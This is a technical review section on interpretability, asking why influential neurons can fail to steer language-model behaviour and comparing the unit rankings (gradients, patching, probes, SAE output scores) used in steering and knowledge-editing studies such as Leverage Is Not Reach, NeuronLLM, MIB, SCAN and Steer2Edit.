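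## Why can an influential unit fail to steer behaviour?

A unit can greatly change later activity without producing the change a researcher wants. Steering succeeds only if the intended behaviour appears and the rest of the output stays coherent. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) searched for a neuron that would make Llama-3.1-8B answer in JSON, a structured data format, instead of prose. JSON answers usually open with a brace, so Liu measured how much each of 57,344 neurons raised the brace's logit relative to those of competing tokens. Many raised it strongly, and one made the model open with a brace on half its prompts. But even the best neuron produced valid JSON on only one in four prompts.

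A search for a neuron that would switch a sort from ascending to descending order also failed. Many neurons disrupted the sorting, but the lists mostly came out scrambled rather than reversed.

### The control window

Liu did find neurons that steer other behaviours, and describes them with a *control window*, the range of doses that are large enough to change the behaviour but too small to wreck the text. An MLP neuron writes along a fixed vector $v$, so a dose $t$ changes the residual stream from $r$ to $r+tv$. Normalisation removes the stream's length before later layers read it, so Liu measures how far a dose turns the stream towards $v$. The two vectors usually start out almost perpendicular, so $r$ and $tv$ form the short sides of a right triangle, and the cosine of the angle between the new stream and $v$ is

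$$\cos\theta=\frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}},\qquad g=\frac{t\|v\|}{\|r\|}.$$

Suppose $r$ has length 100 and $v$ has length 0.5. A dose of 63 adds a vector of length 31.5, so $g$ is 0.315 and the cosine is about 0.30. A dose of 280 adds a vector of length 140, so $g$ is 1.4 and the cosine is about 0.81.

In Liu's experiments, switches in behaviour, such as a change of language, happened at a cosine of around 0.3. Qwen and Llama models collapsed into repetitive or scrambled text at an average $g$ of 1.37 to 1.65, depending on the model, or a cosine of 0.81 to 0.86. In the example, the window therefore runs from a dose of about 63, where behaviour switches, to about 280, where the text collapses. Gemma-3-4B collapsed at a $g$ of only 0.31. A model like that would collapse at a dose of 62 in the example, just before the switch.

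A fixed dose can be misleading because it affects neurons differently. If another neuron's vector had a length of 2 instead of 0.5, a dose of 63 would give a cosine of 0.78, close to collapse. A researcher who tested both neurons at that dose might call the second one destructive when it only needed a smaller dose.

Steering one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B changes addition to multiplication. Given "3 + 4 =", the steered model writes "3 × 4 = 12". The model keeps adding at low steering strengths, switches to multiplying at a cosine of about 0.3 and starts to break down at about 0.75. Steering a neuron in Qwen3-4B switched the answers from English to Chinese on all 12 test prompts, and still did so when the prompt included an instruction to answer only in English.

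For comparison, Liu dosed ten random neurons from the same layer as each of these two, choosing ones that would turn the stream about as far per unit of dose. None caused the switch, and the model went on adding correctly or writing fluent English. To steer behaviour, a neuron must therefore turn the stream in a direction that later layers convert into the intended behaviour, not just turn it far enough.

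The time allowed for the behaviour to appear also matters. For the language neuron, raising the cosine from 0.20 to 0.28 reduced the wait for Chinese text from 96 tokens to one. The arithmetic switch did not appear within the first six tokens at any of 13 doses.

### Coherence can fall before the text collapses

At very high doses, the language neuron still produces Chinese characters, but the text becomes repetitive. A test that only checks for Chinese would count this text as a success. Liu therefore also requires the output to have a minimum variety of word pairs, or of characters if the text is Chinese.

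That check catches complete breakdown but can miss a gradual loss of quality. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered a model's prose between calm and stormy with vectors 5% to 50% as long as the stream vector. These values of $g$, 0.05 to 0.5, are well below the point where Liu's Qwen and Llama models collapsed. Coherence still fell as steering got stronger, and the most effective settings were among those that reduced it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found an average coherence score of 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 when the model was prompted to behave in the desired way.

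A larger dose can even make the intended token less likely. Suppose each unit of dose raises token A's logit by 2 and token B's by 1, and leaves token C's unchanged, starting from logits of 0, 2 and 3. B's probability rises from 26% at zero dose to a peak of 45% at a dose of 1.5, then falls back to 26% at a dose of 3 because A's logit grows faster. A linear score predicts B's logit exactly at every dose, but someone who wants the model to produce B should stop at 1.5.

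Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that most tokens follow this rise and fall in a simplified language model, and report supporting tests on eleven real models. In their theory, tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at smaller doses than tokens that belong to it, so a range of doses favours the concept before the model's output narrows to a few words. The peaks also shift with the prompt, so a dose that works on one prompt may be too large for another.

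### When no dose works

For some neurons, no steering strength changes the behaviour while keeping the text coherent. In Gemma-3, the text collapses before the behaviour can change, perhaps because a single dimension supplies nearly all of the residual stream's norm. An addition in another direction that is small relative to that norm can then overwhelm the dimensions that carry most of the computation.

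Gemma-3 also normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which limits one neuron's effect. Setting a neuron's activation to values as extreme as ±80 never raised the cosine above 0.19. Adding the neuron's vector directly to the stream raised the cosine much further, but the text collapsed at around 0.30. In this model, a score for adding a vector therefore doesn't apply to setting the neuron's activation.

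A neuron can also fail to steer behaviour because it sits too late in the network. Two neurons about nine tenths of the way through Qwen models did not change behaviour at any steering strength that kept the output coherent. Liu suggests that too few layers remained to turn their influence into the behaviour. A late neuron can still work if it directly makes the right token more likely.

### Why slopes can miss a controlling neuron

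Liu claims that ranking units by gradient puts the best controllers near the bottom. The language neuron ranked in the lowest few percent, and the arithmetic neuron ranked last in a pool of 61.

One explanation is that a neuron's slope is proportional to the length of its write vector. Neurons with long vectors therefore tend to rank high, but they also collapse the text at the smallest doses. Suppose two neurons in the same layer have the same effect on the target per unit of vector length, but their vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 2. The second has four times the slope and reaches a $g$ of 1.4 at a dose of 70 instead of 280. In a linear model, both have the same effect on the target by the time the text collapses. Dividing each slope by the vector's length removes this bias, so the bias is not a reason to abandon summing over paths.

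Liu's main explanation is that controlling neurons write in a direction almost perpendicular to the one from which the model reads out the behaviour. Their first-order effect is therefore close to zero, but later layers amplify the perpendicular change until the model switches to a different behaviour.

This amplification has to be nonlinear, because a backward pass already accounts for linear amplification. Suppose, for example, that the new behaviour's lead over the old one is $-1+12c^2$ logits, where $c$ is the cosine. The slope at $c=0$ is zero, so a linear score predicts no effect. But at $c=0.3$ the lead is 0.08, so the behaviour has switched.

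Liu tried to predict the switching point from the curvature and concluded that no single formula works for every behaviour. Curvature was also a poor way to find controllers. In a test of 200 neurons from two Qwen models, some had up to six times the arithmetic neuron's curvature but did not control the operator.

The evidence for the perpendicular explanation is thin in the two cases described here. Liu reports angles only for neurons that affect refusals. Liu describes the arithmetic neuron in the main text as an exception that writes directly along the readout direction, but calls it "off-axis" in a figure caption.

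### How well can Liu predict the window?

*Leverage Is Not Reach* is a single-author preprint, and Liu chose most of the neurons because they illustrate the theory. The cosine formula matched measurements to two decimal places in six models, but the match mainly confirms the geometry of adding perpendicular vectors. As Liu acknowledges, the rule that control requires a switching point below the collapse point is nearly a definition. The theory is therefore informative only if it predicts those points in advance.

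The collapse point is fairly consistent. Liu tested 24 random neurons in each of six models, and within each Qwen or Llama model, the standard deviation of the collapse point was roughly a third of its average. The switching point is much harder to predict, and Liu estimates it mainly from the type of behaviour.

Liu then recorded predictions for 15 held-out neurons before dosing them. All 15 were related to refusals, so the test didn't cover language or arithmetic. The predicted collapse cosines were off by 0.14 on average. Most of the predicted switching points were 0.45, while the measured ones ranged from 0.22 to 0.70.

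Liu correctly predicted whether a neuron had a usable window in 11 of 15 cases, while always guessing that it did would have been right in 10. Liu did better only because of two Gemma-3 neurons, which it correctly predicted had no usable window. On the other 13, Liu was right 9 times and the constant guess 10 times. The predicted window is a sensible way to plan a dose test, but it can't yet replace one.

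The two low-slope neurons in the gradient result prove that ranking units by slope can miss good controllers, but two examples are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Does this count against path-based scores?

The gradient that failed is itself a path-based score, but one calculated only at the stream's normal state and only for the next token.

The problem with the language neuron seems to be the starting point. Inside the window, the neuron's effect appears in the first generated token, so testing it at the intended dose would detect the effect using the same target. Averaging slopes along the whole dose should also work.

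The score for the arithmetic neuron also had the wrong target. It measured the effect on the next token, but the model writes "3 × 4 =" before it reaches "12". When Liu compared the probabilities of the complete answers, the dose raised the product's log-probability relative to the sum's from −3.5 to about −0.4, so a score that targeted the answer could have detected an effect.

The model did switch when it wrote freely, but the product never overtook the sum in this test. Part of this difference comes from comparing answers of different lengths. Liu also argues that the tokens the model has already written help to complete the switch. This second effect is a harder problem for path sums, because choosing a token is a discrete step, and an ordinary backward pass through one prediction doesn't include routes that run through text the model has yet to write.

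So the result is stronger evidence against slopes measured at one point for one output than against path-based scores in general. Liu also limits the claim to local next-token gradients, excluding methods that average slopes or follow the generated text.

### Neurons that affect everything

A unit can also fail to steer because it affects too much. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, looked for the smallest sets of neurons that a language model can't do without. They added random noise to the input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then silenced the top-ranked neurons, adding one at a time, until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

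Across 21 models, the sets contained between 3 and 45 neurons. Silencing seven neurons in Llama-3.3-70B raised its perplexity from about 5 to nearly 4 million. Silencing three in Qwen2.5-72B raised it from about 10 to 22,000. (The abstract gives a rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude for a 72-billion-weight model, but that figure belongs to Gemma-7B.) Silencing also reduced the scores of three models of around 70 billion weights to zero on all seven benchmarks tested, which covered topics including science, maths and code. The damaged Llama model answered every sample question, including one about the capital of France, with a string of backslashes.

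Most of these units were in the matrix that produces an MLP's output, so each seems to be a single entry in that output rather than a hidden neuron with its own write vector. They are therefore probably not neurons in Liu's sense.

The collapse depended on removing the whole set. In Llama-3.2-1B, silencing any three of the four critical neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 24.9, while silencing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. The dose mattered just as much. Qin and colleagues multiplied the critical neurons' activations in Llama-3.3-70B by different factors:

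| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 5.54 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 1,296 |

Changing the activation by 20% near its normal value does almost nothing, so a gradient measured there would be of little use in predicting the collapse. Gradients also did little to identify Liu's controllers. When Liu's team silenced as many as 1,000 neurons chosen by gradient instead, perplexity rose only modestly.

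Their ranking isn't path-based either. Like the input sensitivities in Moon's method, it measures how easily the input moves a neuron, not how the neuron affects later activity. The evidence that these neurons are influential comes from the silencing tests, which don't reveal any particular behaviour that someone could turn up or down. An untargeted score that measured the effect of removing whole groups of neurons would probably rank these near the top, even though they would be among the worst choices for steering.

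### What a score would need to add

To find units that can steer, a score needs a target, a penalty for side effects and a range of doses. One way to combine them is

$$S_i=\max_{g\in[g_{\min},\,g_{\max}]}\big(\Delta_i(g)-\lambda\,C_i(g)\big),$$

where $\Delta_i(g)$ is the change in the target when unit $i$ receives a dose of relative size $g$, $C_i(g)$ is the size of the side effects, and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. Target controllability supplies only the target. Sato's task-weighted score also counts the effort of keeping other activity in place, but it assumes a linear system.

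Penalizing side effects can reverse a ranking based on influence over the target. Suppose that, per unit of dose, unit F raises the target by 2 and changes each of ten unrelated outputs by 2, while unit H raises the target by 1 and changes each unrelated output by 0.1. F ranks first by influence. But raising the target by 2 takes a dose of 1 at F, which changes each unrelated output by 2, or a dose of 2 at H, which changes each by only 0.2. The summed squares of these side effects are 40 for F and 0.4 for H.

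Some side effects are close to the behaviour that the researcher wants to fix. In an earlier paper, Liu's *Perturbation Probing* (2026), silencing 20 neurons in Qwen3.5-2B reduced how often the model gave in when users pushed back over several turns, from 36.7% to zero on 30 questions. But it also made the model less likely to correct false claims in single-turn conversations. A test that covered only the longer conversations would have missed this side effect.

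*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracks possible side effects at each dose, including how far the activations move, how improbable the new text is under the unsteered model, and how long the answers become. When used to steer for compassion, one method lengthened the average answer from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high doses. A longer answer can still be coherent, so a coherence score alone might not reveal this change.

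A researcher can also set a minimum standard instead of choosing $\lambda$. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests five strengths at each of two layers and selects the setting that produces the most of the desired trait with a coherence score of at least 75. It then tries smaller steps around that strength. The initial search uses only five questions per setting, so it might miss rare failures.

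The same procedure would work for single units, with doses expressed as $g$ so that neurons with different write vectors are comparable. Testing every neuron in a large model would be too slow, so the researcher still needs a shortlist. A shortlist based only on slopes would probably have left out both the language neuron and the arithmetic one. Liu looks for candidates by comparing activations on contrasting prompts, which needs no backward pass. Neurons found this way may be active without affecting behaviour, but the dose test can then rule them out.

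## Which rankings pick better units in steering and editing experiments?

A dose test can rule out bad units on a ranking's shortlist, but it can't find good units that the ranking left off. An experiment can compare rankings by steering or editing a model through the top units from each and measuring which set produces the intended behaviour with the least damage.

For a fair comparison, only the ranking should differ. Each set needs the same number of units and comparable doses, because a larger intervention may have more effect wherever it is applied. The sets should also come from the same layers, because a ranking can do well by picking a good layer rather than good neurons within it. There is one such case in pruning, where shuffling the chosen weights within each layer did no harm. A random control drawn from the same layers would reveal this, but it needs several draws, since a single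 random set can do well by chance. The test should also use prompts that were not used for the ranking, and measure what else changed in the output. None of the experiments below meets all of these conditions.

### Attention heads for long answers

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, looked for attention heads that control a whole answer, such as whether the model replies in verse. They gave a model the same question twice, once with an instruction to answer in prose and once with an instruction to answer in verse, and saved both answers. They then ran the prose prompt again with one head's output $z$ replaced by its output $z'$ from the verse prompt. The head's score is

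$$\log p(r_{\text{verse}}\mid z\leftarrow z')-\log p(r_{\text{prose}}\mid z\leftarrow z'),$$

where $r_{\text{verse}}$ and $r_{\text{prose}}$ are the complete saved answers. Scoring complete answers avoids the trouble that Liu's arithmetic neuron had with a next-token target.

The patched output passes through every later layer, so this score is a measured version of the path sum. The team also tried attribution patching, which estimates the same quantity from gradients, and knockouts, which set a head's output to zero. For comparison, they picked heads at random and with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a head's activations. Probing ranks heads by how well their activations indicate which kind of answer the text contains, not by their effect on the output.

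The experiments covered three models with 10 to 14 billion weights and three tasks: answering in verse, giving less sycophantic feedback, and refusing harmless requests, which is useful only as a test. For each ranking, the team steered 12 different shares of the heads, from 1% to 100%, at ten doses. A response counted as a success only if another model gave it top marks for the intended behaviour, fluency and relevance. The table covers steering that added the average difference between the two kinds of prompt to each chosen head. It gives success rates averaged over the three models and all 120 combinations of share and dose.

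| Ranking | Less sycophancy | Verse | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Attribution patching | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Knockouts | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Linear probes | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Random heads | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Attribution patching did as well as activation patching with far less computation. Both beat the probes and the random heads on all three tasks. This is probably the clearest evidence that a path-based score can choose better units for steering than an activity-based score.

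The advantage depends on how the heads are steered. When the team replaced each head's output with its average from the verse prompts, the probes did better on verse, at 0.30 against 0.16 for activation patching. The choice of heads also mattered less when the intervention was trained. At least one of the team's three rankings significantly beat the probes or the random heads in 94% of comparisons with the untrained difference vectors, and in 44% with a trained intervention. Both percentages favor the rankings, because a win by any of the three counts.

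The results also depend on the number of heads steered, which the averages don't show. On Qwen, with 3% of the heads and the best dose, heads chosen by activation patching reached 80% on the refusal task, compared with 44% for random heads. With 10% of the heads, the random ones did slightly better, at 94% against 88%. Steering every head at the lowest dose succeeded 94% of the time on refusal and verse and every time on sycophancy. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that selecting heads may be unnecessary for simple two-way choices like these, and suggest that it will matter more for finer-grained goals or several goals at once.

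Qwen's verse results show why a random control needs several draws. At the highest dose, a random 6% of the heads succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 0% for a random 5% and 38% for a random 7%. Anyone who had tested only the 6% set would have concluded that ranking the heads was unnecessary.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the team used the same 50 prompt pairs per task to rank the heads, build the steering vectors and compare the rankings. When they applied the best settings from their own rankings to new datasets, success fell to 10–30% for sycophancy and was 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse. That test measures how well the chosen heads transfer, but not whether they still beat the probes or random heads on new prompts.

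### Neurons for multiple-choice questions

*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuronLLM, a method that ranks individual MLP neurons by their effect on the probability of the correct option relative to the other three. A neuron's score is its activation multiplied by the average slope of this target with respect to the activation, estimated at 16 points as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. The slope includes every route from the neuron to the target. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, the method adds up the scores over three versions of each question with the options in different orders. It labels the neurons with the highest totals "good" and those with the lowest "bad".

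The NeuronLLM study ranked neurons on five examples per task and tested them on 100 held-out ones. To raise accuracy, it doubled the activations of good neurons and silenced bad ones, and to lower accuracy it did the reverse. Each method could change 100 neurons. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, changing the neurons NeuronLLM chose cut accuracy by 51% of its original value, averaged over four tasks, or raised it by 17%. Changing the 100 most active neurons or 100 random ones had almost no effect in that model, and neither control moved average accuracy by more than 0.8% in the intended direction in any of the three models tested.

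Doubling or silencing a neuron changes it by the size of its own activation, so the most active neurons changed the most. Their failure is therefore especially strong evidence against choosing neurons by activation. The random neurons are a weaker control because many were probably close to zero already, so doubling or silencing them changed little. They also came from all layers, while NeuronLLM's neurons were mostly in the middle and top layers, so some of NeuronLLM's advantage may come from the choice of layers.

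In Llama 2 7B, three earlier slope-based rankings cut accuracy by 13% to 35%, more than the controls but less than NeuronLLM. They add up the same kind of slopes but for different targets, and none of them uses bad neurons. Li and colleagues also reported the best of eleven mixtures of good and bad neurons, which most helps a method that finds both. When they gave the strongest rival its own bad neurons, its effect rose from 35% to 40%, and when they limited NeuronLLM to good neurons, its effect fell to 42%. So the choice of target seems to help, but by less than the difference in the main results.

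Some neurons helped with one task and hurt performance on another. Those that mattered for only one task mainly affected that task, which is a partial check on side effects. But all the tests were multiple-choice, so they don't measure whether the model still writes coherent text.

Changing which of four options a model chooses is also a modest goal. In a 2025 re-test of language neurons (neurons associated with particular languages), intervening on them cut output in the undesired language by only 0.83% on average. Liu did find one that reliably switched Qwen3-4B to Chinese, but the low average suggests that labelling neurons by language is a poor way to find the ones that control the output language.

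### Features chosen by their effect on the output

For sparse-autoencoder features, the usual alternative to an output-based score is a label describing which texts activate the feature. In steering tests by Arad and colleagues, keeping only features with high output scores roughly doubled success, while keeping random subsets of the same size did not improve it. The output score is measured by steering a feature strongly on one neutral prompt, so it includes the feature's effect through every route to the output and does not assume that the effect is linear.

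Features in later layers tend to have higher output scores, so the filter might have helped only by selecting those layers. Arad and colleagues checked this by repeating the test within the later layers of each model. The filter still raised the average number of listed tokens in a steered text from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4, so the layer explains only part of the gain.

They also tested the filter on AxBench, a benchmark on which SAE features had previously done badly. It scores steered text for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instructions, then combines the three. The paper describes the improvement as nearly threefold, but that is relative to the benchmark's published results. The team's own run without the filter had already scored well above those:

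| Method (Gemma-2-9B) | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, team's run without filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering method trained on each concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter itself improved the score by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Even these figures overstate its benefit, because each feature in the benchmark belongs to a concept, and discarding a feature also discards that attempt to steer toward the concept. The filtered average therefore covers an easier set of attempts than the other methods' averages. Someone who needs to steer toward a particular concept can use the filter to identify a feature that is unlikely to work, but they can't drop the concept and still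 have to find a better feature.

A feature that affects the output is not always useful for steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) took the 300 features that were most active on a task relative to neutral text, then discarded those that barely changed the model's output probabilities. In a model with 9 billion weights, 2.7% of the features tested at layer 20 failed to respond within the range of doses, compared with 46% at layer 36. This is a reason not to assume that features in later layers are easier to steer. The filter counts any change in the output, whereas Arad and colleagues count a rise in particular tokens, so a feature could pass the filter by moving the model in the wrong direction.

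*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that activity-based rankings may put only some of the relevant features in the top group, because SAEs often split one concept between several similar features. Features whose directions closely matched that of a probe for the behaviour steered about equally well, which suggests choosing related features together. A ranking that scores each feature separately, whether by activity or by paths, cannot do this.

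### Localisation benchmarks

A benchmark can compare many more rankings than a steering study can, because it needs no judge to read the output. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, introduced one with four tasks and five models. In its circuit track, a method ranks the parts of a model or the links between them. The benchmark then keeps only the highest-ranked share $k$, and checks how well the reduced model performs the task. If $f(k)$ is the performance that remains, scaled so that the full model scores 1, one of its two measures is

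$$\text{CMD}=\int_0^1|1-f(k)|\,dk,$$

for which lower is better. The other is the area under $f(k)$ itself, for which higher is better. A set of links that performs the task more strongly than the full model, with $f=1.2$, improves the area but worsens the CMD. Someone who wants to amplify a behaviour might actually prefer that set.

The best methods in this track were attribution methods, which use slopes, and methods that use optimisation to learn which links to keep. According to Arora and colleagues, the two best attribution methods were ordinary attribution patching of links and a version that averages slopes between two inputs. Both estimate the effect of patching linearly, so rankings can be highly competitive without a separate patching run for every link. Arora and colleagues then replaced the slopes in both methods with RelP's modified slopes. They report that RelP also works well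 for links between larger modules in Llama 3.1, although their work mainly concerns neurons.

Teams competed on the same benchmark later that year. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two approaches were particularly effective at finding circuits: combining several rankings, and filtering out components with unstable contributions. Filtering seems sensible for steering too, because it is hard to choose how strongly to steer a unit whose effect varies between prompts.

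A high score on this benchmark doesn't show that a ranking finds units that steer. The test keeps the top-ranked links and disables the rest, so a ranking gets credit for including links that every answer needs. Influential features of that general kind were of little use when Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another. The benchmark's other track tests how well methods locate the representation of a particular variable, such as a quantity the model computes on the way to its answer. SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons on that track, so translating a model into features doesn't guarantee better units.

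### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

Editing researchers originally expected localisation to show them which weights to change. ROME's designers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which MLPs to edit, and settled on those in the middle layers. Causal tracing adds noise to the tokens that name a subject, so that the model can no longer recall a fact about it, and then restores the original activations in one place at a time. The designers took the places where this brought back the correct answer to be where the model retrieves the fact.

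Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. For individual facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they compared the tracing result at each layer with the success of an edit at the same layer. The two were almost unrelated. An edit could succeed in a layer where tracing had found little, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did. They also tried several variants of editing, including erasing and amplifying facts. Tracing was related to success in one variant, but the choice of layer was still the better predictor.

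Later work qualified the result but did not overturn it. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, separated the components that look up a fact from those that carry it to the output. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the question changed format and were harder to undo by retraining. Localisation may therefore help if it identifies what a component does, not only how much it affects the answer. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe their results as stronger than the 2023 finding, but they steered attention heads, whereas Hase and colleagues rewrote MLP weights, so the two studies answer different questions.

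Another criticism concerns using successful edits as evidence. Wang and Veitch, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), found that well-optimised edits at randomly chosen places could work as well as aligning the full model. A trained intervention can apparently work even with poorly chosen units, as it did in the attention-head experiments.

### Why the best place to steer may be the wrong place to rewrite

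A short calculation shows how the two can come apart. Suppose an MLP multiplies its neurons' activations $h$ by an output matrix $W$, and let $t$ hold the total influence of each dimension of the result on the answer's logit. The MLP's current contribution is approximately $t^\top Wh$. Changing the matrix by $\Delta W$ moves the logit by about $t^\top\Delta W\,h$, and the most that a change of size $\varepsilon$ can achieve is

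$$\varepsilon\,\|t\|\,\|h\|.$$

$W$ has dropped out. How much a layer contributes now therefore doesn't determine how easily someone can make it contribute something else.

Suppose layer A contributes 3 to the current answer and layer B contributes nothing, but $\|t\|\|h\|$ is 1 for A and 4 for B. An edit of size 0.5 can raise the new answer by 0.5 at A and by 2 at B, although tracing would probably have picked A. Side effects depend on how similar the activations on other prompts are to $h$. If an unrelated prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with $h$ at layer B and 0.1 at layer A, and is otherwise alike, the edit also raises the new answer there by 1.8 at B and 0.05 at A, so B is easier to change but A is more precise.

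The same distinction applies to neurons within a layer. Steering neuron $j$ by a fixed amount has an effect proportional to $t^\top w_j$, where $w_j$ is the vector the neuron writes. Changing $w_j$ by a vector of norm $\varepsilon$ has an effect of at most $\varepsilon|a_j|\|t\|$, where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation. Since $\|t\|$ is the same for every neuron in the layer at a given token, this bound ranks neurons for editing by $|a_j|$ alone.

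| Neuron | Activation | Effect of steering, per unit of dose | Largest effect of rewriting, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| K | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 |

Neuron K is 20 times better for steering, and neuron J is 25 times better for rewriting. So although activity was a poor guide to steering, it is a reasonable guide to where an edit of the output weights will take effect. A good editing target must also be inactive on prompts that the edit should not affect.

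### Knowledge edits through all-path attribution

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) chooses features for knowledge edits with a sum over all paths. (A different Liu wrote *Leverage Is Not Reach*.) The method builds an attribution graph for the old answer, calculates $(I-A)^{-1}-I$ and prunes the weaker links. From the features that remain, it picks those active on the last token of the subject's name. It then trains new output vectors for those features until the model gives the new answer.

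SCAN does not change the model's weights. When a later prompt produces a graph with enough of the same features, SCAN adds the difference between the new and old output vectors to the activations. By the definitions used here, this is steering that applies only to certain prompts, although the SCAN paper classes it as editing.

After 1,000 successive edits to Qwen3-8B on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts for models to adopt, the results were:

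| Method | Edited prompts answered as intended | Rephrased prompts answered as intended | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 100% | 98.3% | 93.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 91.9% | 25.9% | 74.5% |
| MELO | 88.0% | 32.5% | 64.6% |
| GRACE | 100% | 0.7% | nearly 100% |

The gain on rephrased prompts is large, and SCAN also did well on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It preserved performance on six general benchmarks after 3,000 edits, while scores for MEMIT and RECT, which change the weights, fell toward zero after 2,000. But SCAN leaves the weights alone and intervenes only on matching prompts, so it should do little harm elsewhere, whichever features it uses. Liu and colleagues compare complete editing methods and don't report a version of SCAN with features chosen at random or only because they were active, so their results can't show how much the path sum contributed.

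One of SCAN's checks suggests that attribution alone wasn't enough to choose the right features. SCAN has to recognise a rephrased question by how much its features overlap with those of the original. In Qwen3-8B, it recognised 42% of rephrased prompts when features were chosen by attribution alone. Keeping only the features that were active on the last token of the subject's name raised this to 99%. The same filter raised the share of unrelated prompts that SCAN correctly left alone from 41% to 93%.

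The reason is that some features in the graph aren't specific to the subject, which also spoiled Birardi and Paulo's swaps. For a question about the mother tongue of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes, the graph included a feature that promotes "Spanish", "English" and "Arabic". This feature helps the model name a language but isn't specific to Stieltjes, and it also appeared in the graph for another Dutch speaker. The filter removes such features based on where they are active, information that a path sum doesn't include.

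The paper's path sum multiplies the links along each path. Each link already includes the activation of the feature it comes from, so the product counts the activation of every intermediate feature an extra time. In the five-unit network, with a and b both at 1, this gives scores of 0.36 for a and 0.50 for b, while their actual contributions to y are 0.1 and 0.8. The ranking is still correct here, but a path through a very active feature could easily score higher than a more important path.

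### Turning a steering vector into weight changes

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, do change the weights. They begin with a steering vector $v$ for each layer, the average difference between the layer's outputs in responses with and without the desired behaviour. Every attention head and MLP neuron then gets a score

$$g_i=\cos(v,\,W_i\mu_i),$$

where $W_i\mu_i$ is what the unit writes on average. A positive score means that the unit already writes in the desired direction. Two settings turn the score into an edit: $\rho$, which limits the overall amount of editing, and $\alpha$, which controls how many units are left out. Units with scores between $-\rho\alpha$ and $\rho\alpha$ get no edit. For the rest, the method moves the score toward zero by $\rho\alpha$ and divides the result by $\rho(1-\alpha)$ to get the strength of the edit. With $\rho=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.6$, a unit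 with a score of 0.5 gets an edit of 1.0, one with −0.4 gets −0.5, and one with 0.2 is left alone. The edit makes the unit write more or less along $v$, mainly on inputs where it was already doing so.

This score compares a unit's output with a direction in the same layer and does not account for what later layers do with either, so it is not path-based. A head that causes a refusal by influencing later heads, for example, could score zero. Even so, the paper reports that the edited models did better than models steered with whole-layer vectors when performance on unrelated tasks was equal. The average advantages were 17.2% on resisting harmful requests, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning.

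The baselines for those figures steer whole layers, so the comparison tests selective editing against broad steering, not one ranking of units against another. A set of ablations comes closer to comparing rankings. The full method's combined score for the behaviour and general performance averaged 0.427 over six models. Editing every unit lowered the average to 0.076, though Gemma-2-2B did about as well that way as with the full method. Replacing the graded strengths with a hard cut-off that kept the same number of units gave 0.271, which suggests that how editing strength is divided among units matters a good deal, whatever the ranking.

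The worst variant, at 0.039, ranked units by their raw contribution along $v$ instead of by the cosine. Sun and colleagues conclude that scores must be normalised, because layers with large outputs otherwise dominate. That is plausible, but the score sets the size of each edit as well as the choice of units, so the poor result may have come from edits that were too large. The team could have separated these effects by choosing units with one score and setting edit strengths with the other.

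The edits for safety and truthfulness fell mainly on a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over many MLP neurons. A study that ranks only heads might therefore find good units for changing refusals but miss most of the units useful for changing reasoning length.

### The missing comparison

The table lists which alternatives each study tested against its own way of choosing units.

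| Study | Basis of the ranking | Weight size | Connection strength | Activation | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sankaranarayanan and colleagues | Patching, measured or estimated | No | No | Yes, with probes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Averaged slopes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arad and colleagues | Measured effect on output | No | No | No | Yes |
| Birardi and Paulo | Normalised influence | No | No | Partly, through labels | Yes |
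| Liu and colleagues | Sum over all paths | No | No | No | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Alignment with a steering vector (not path-based) | No | No | No | No |

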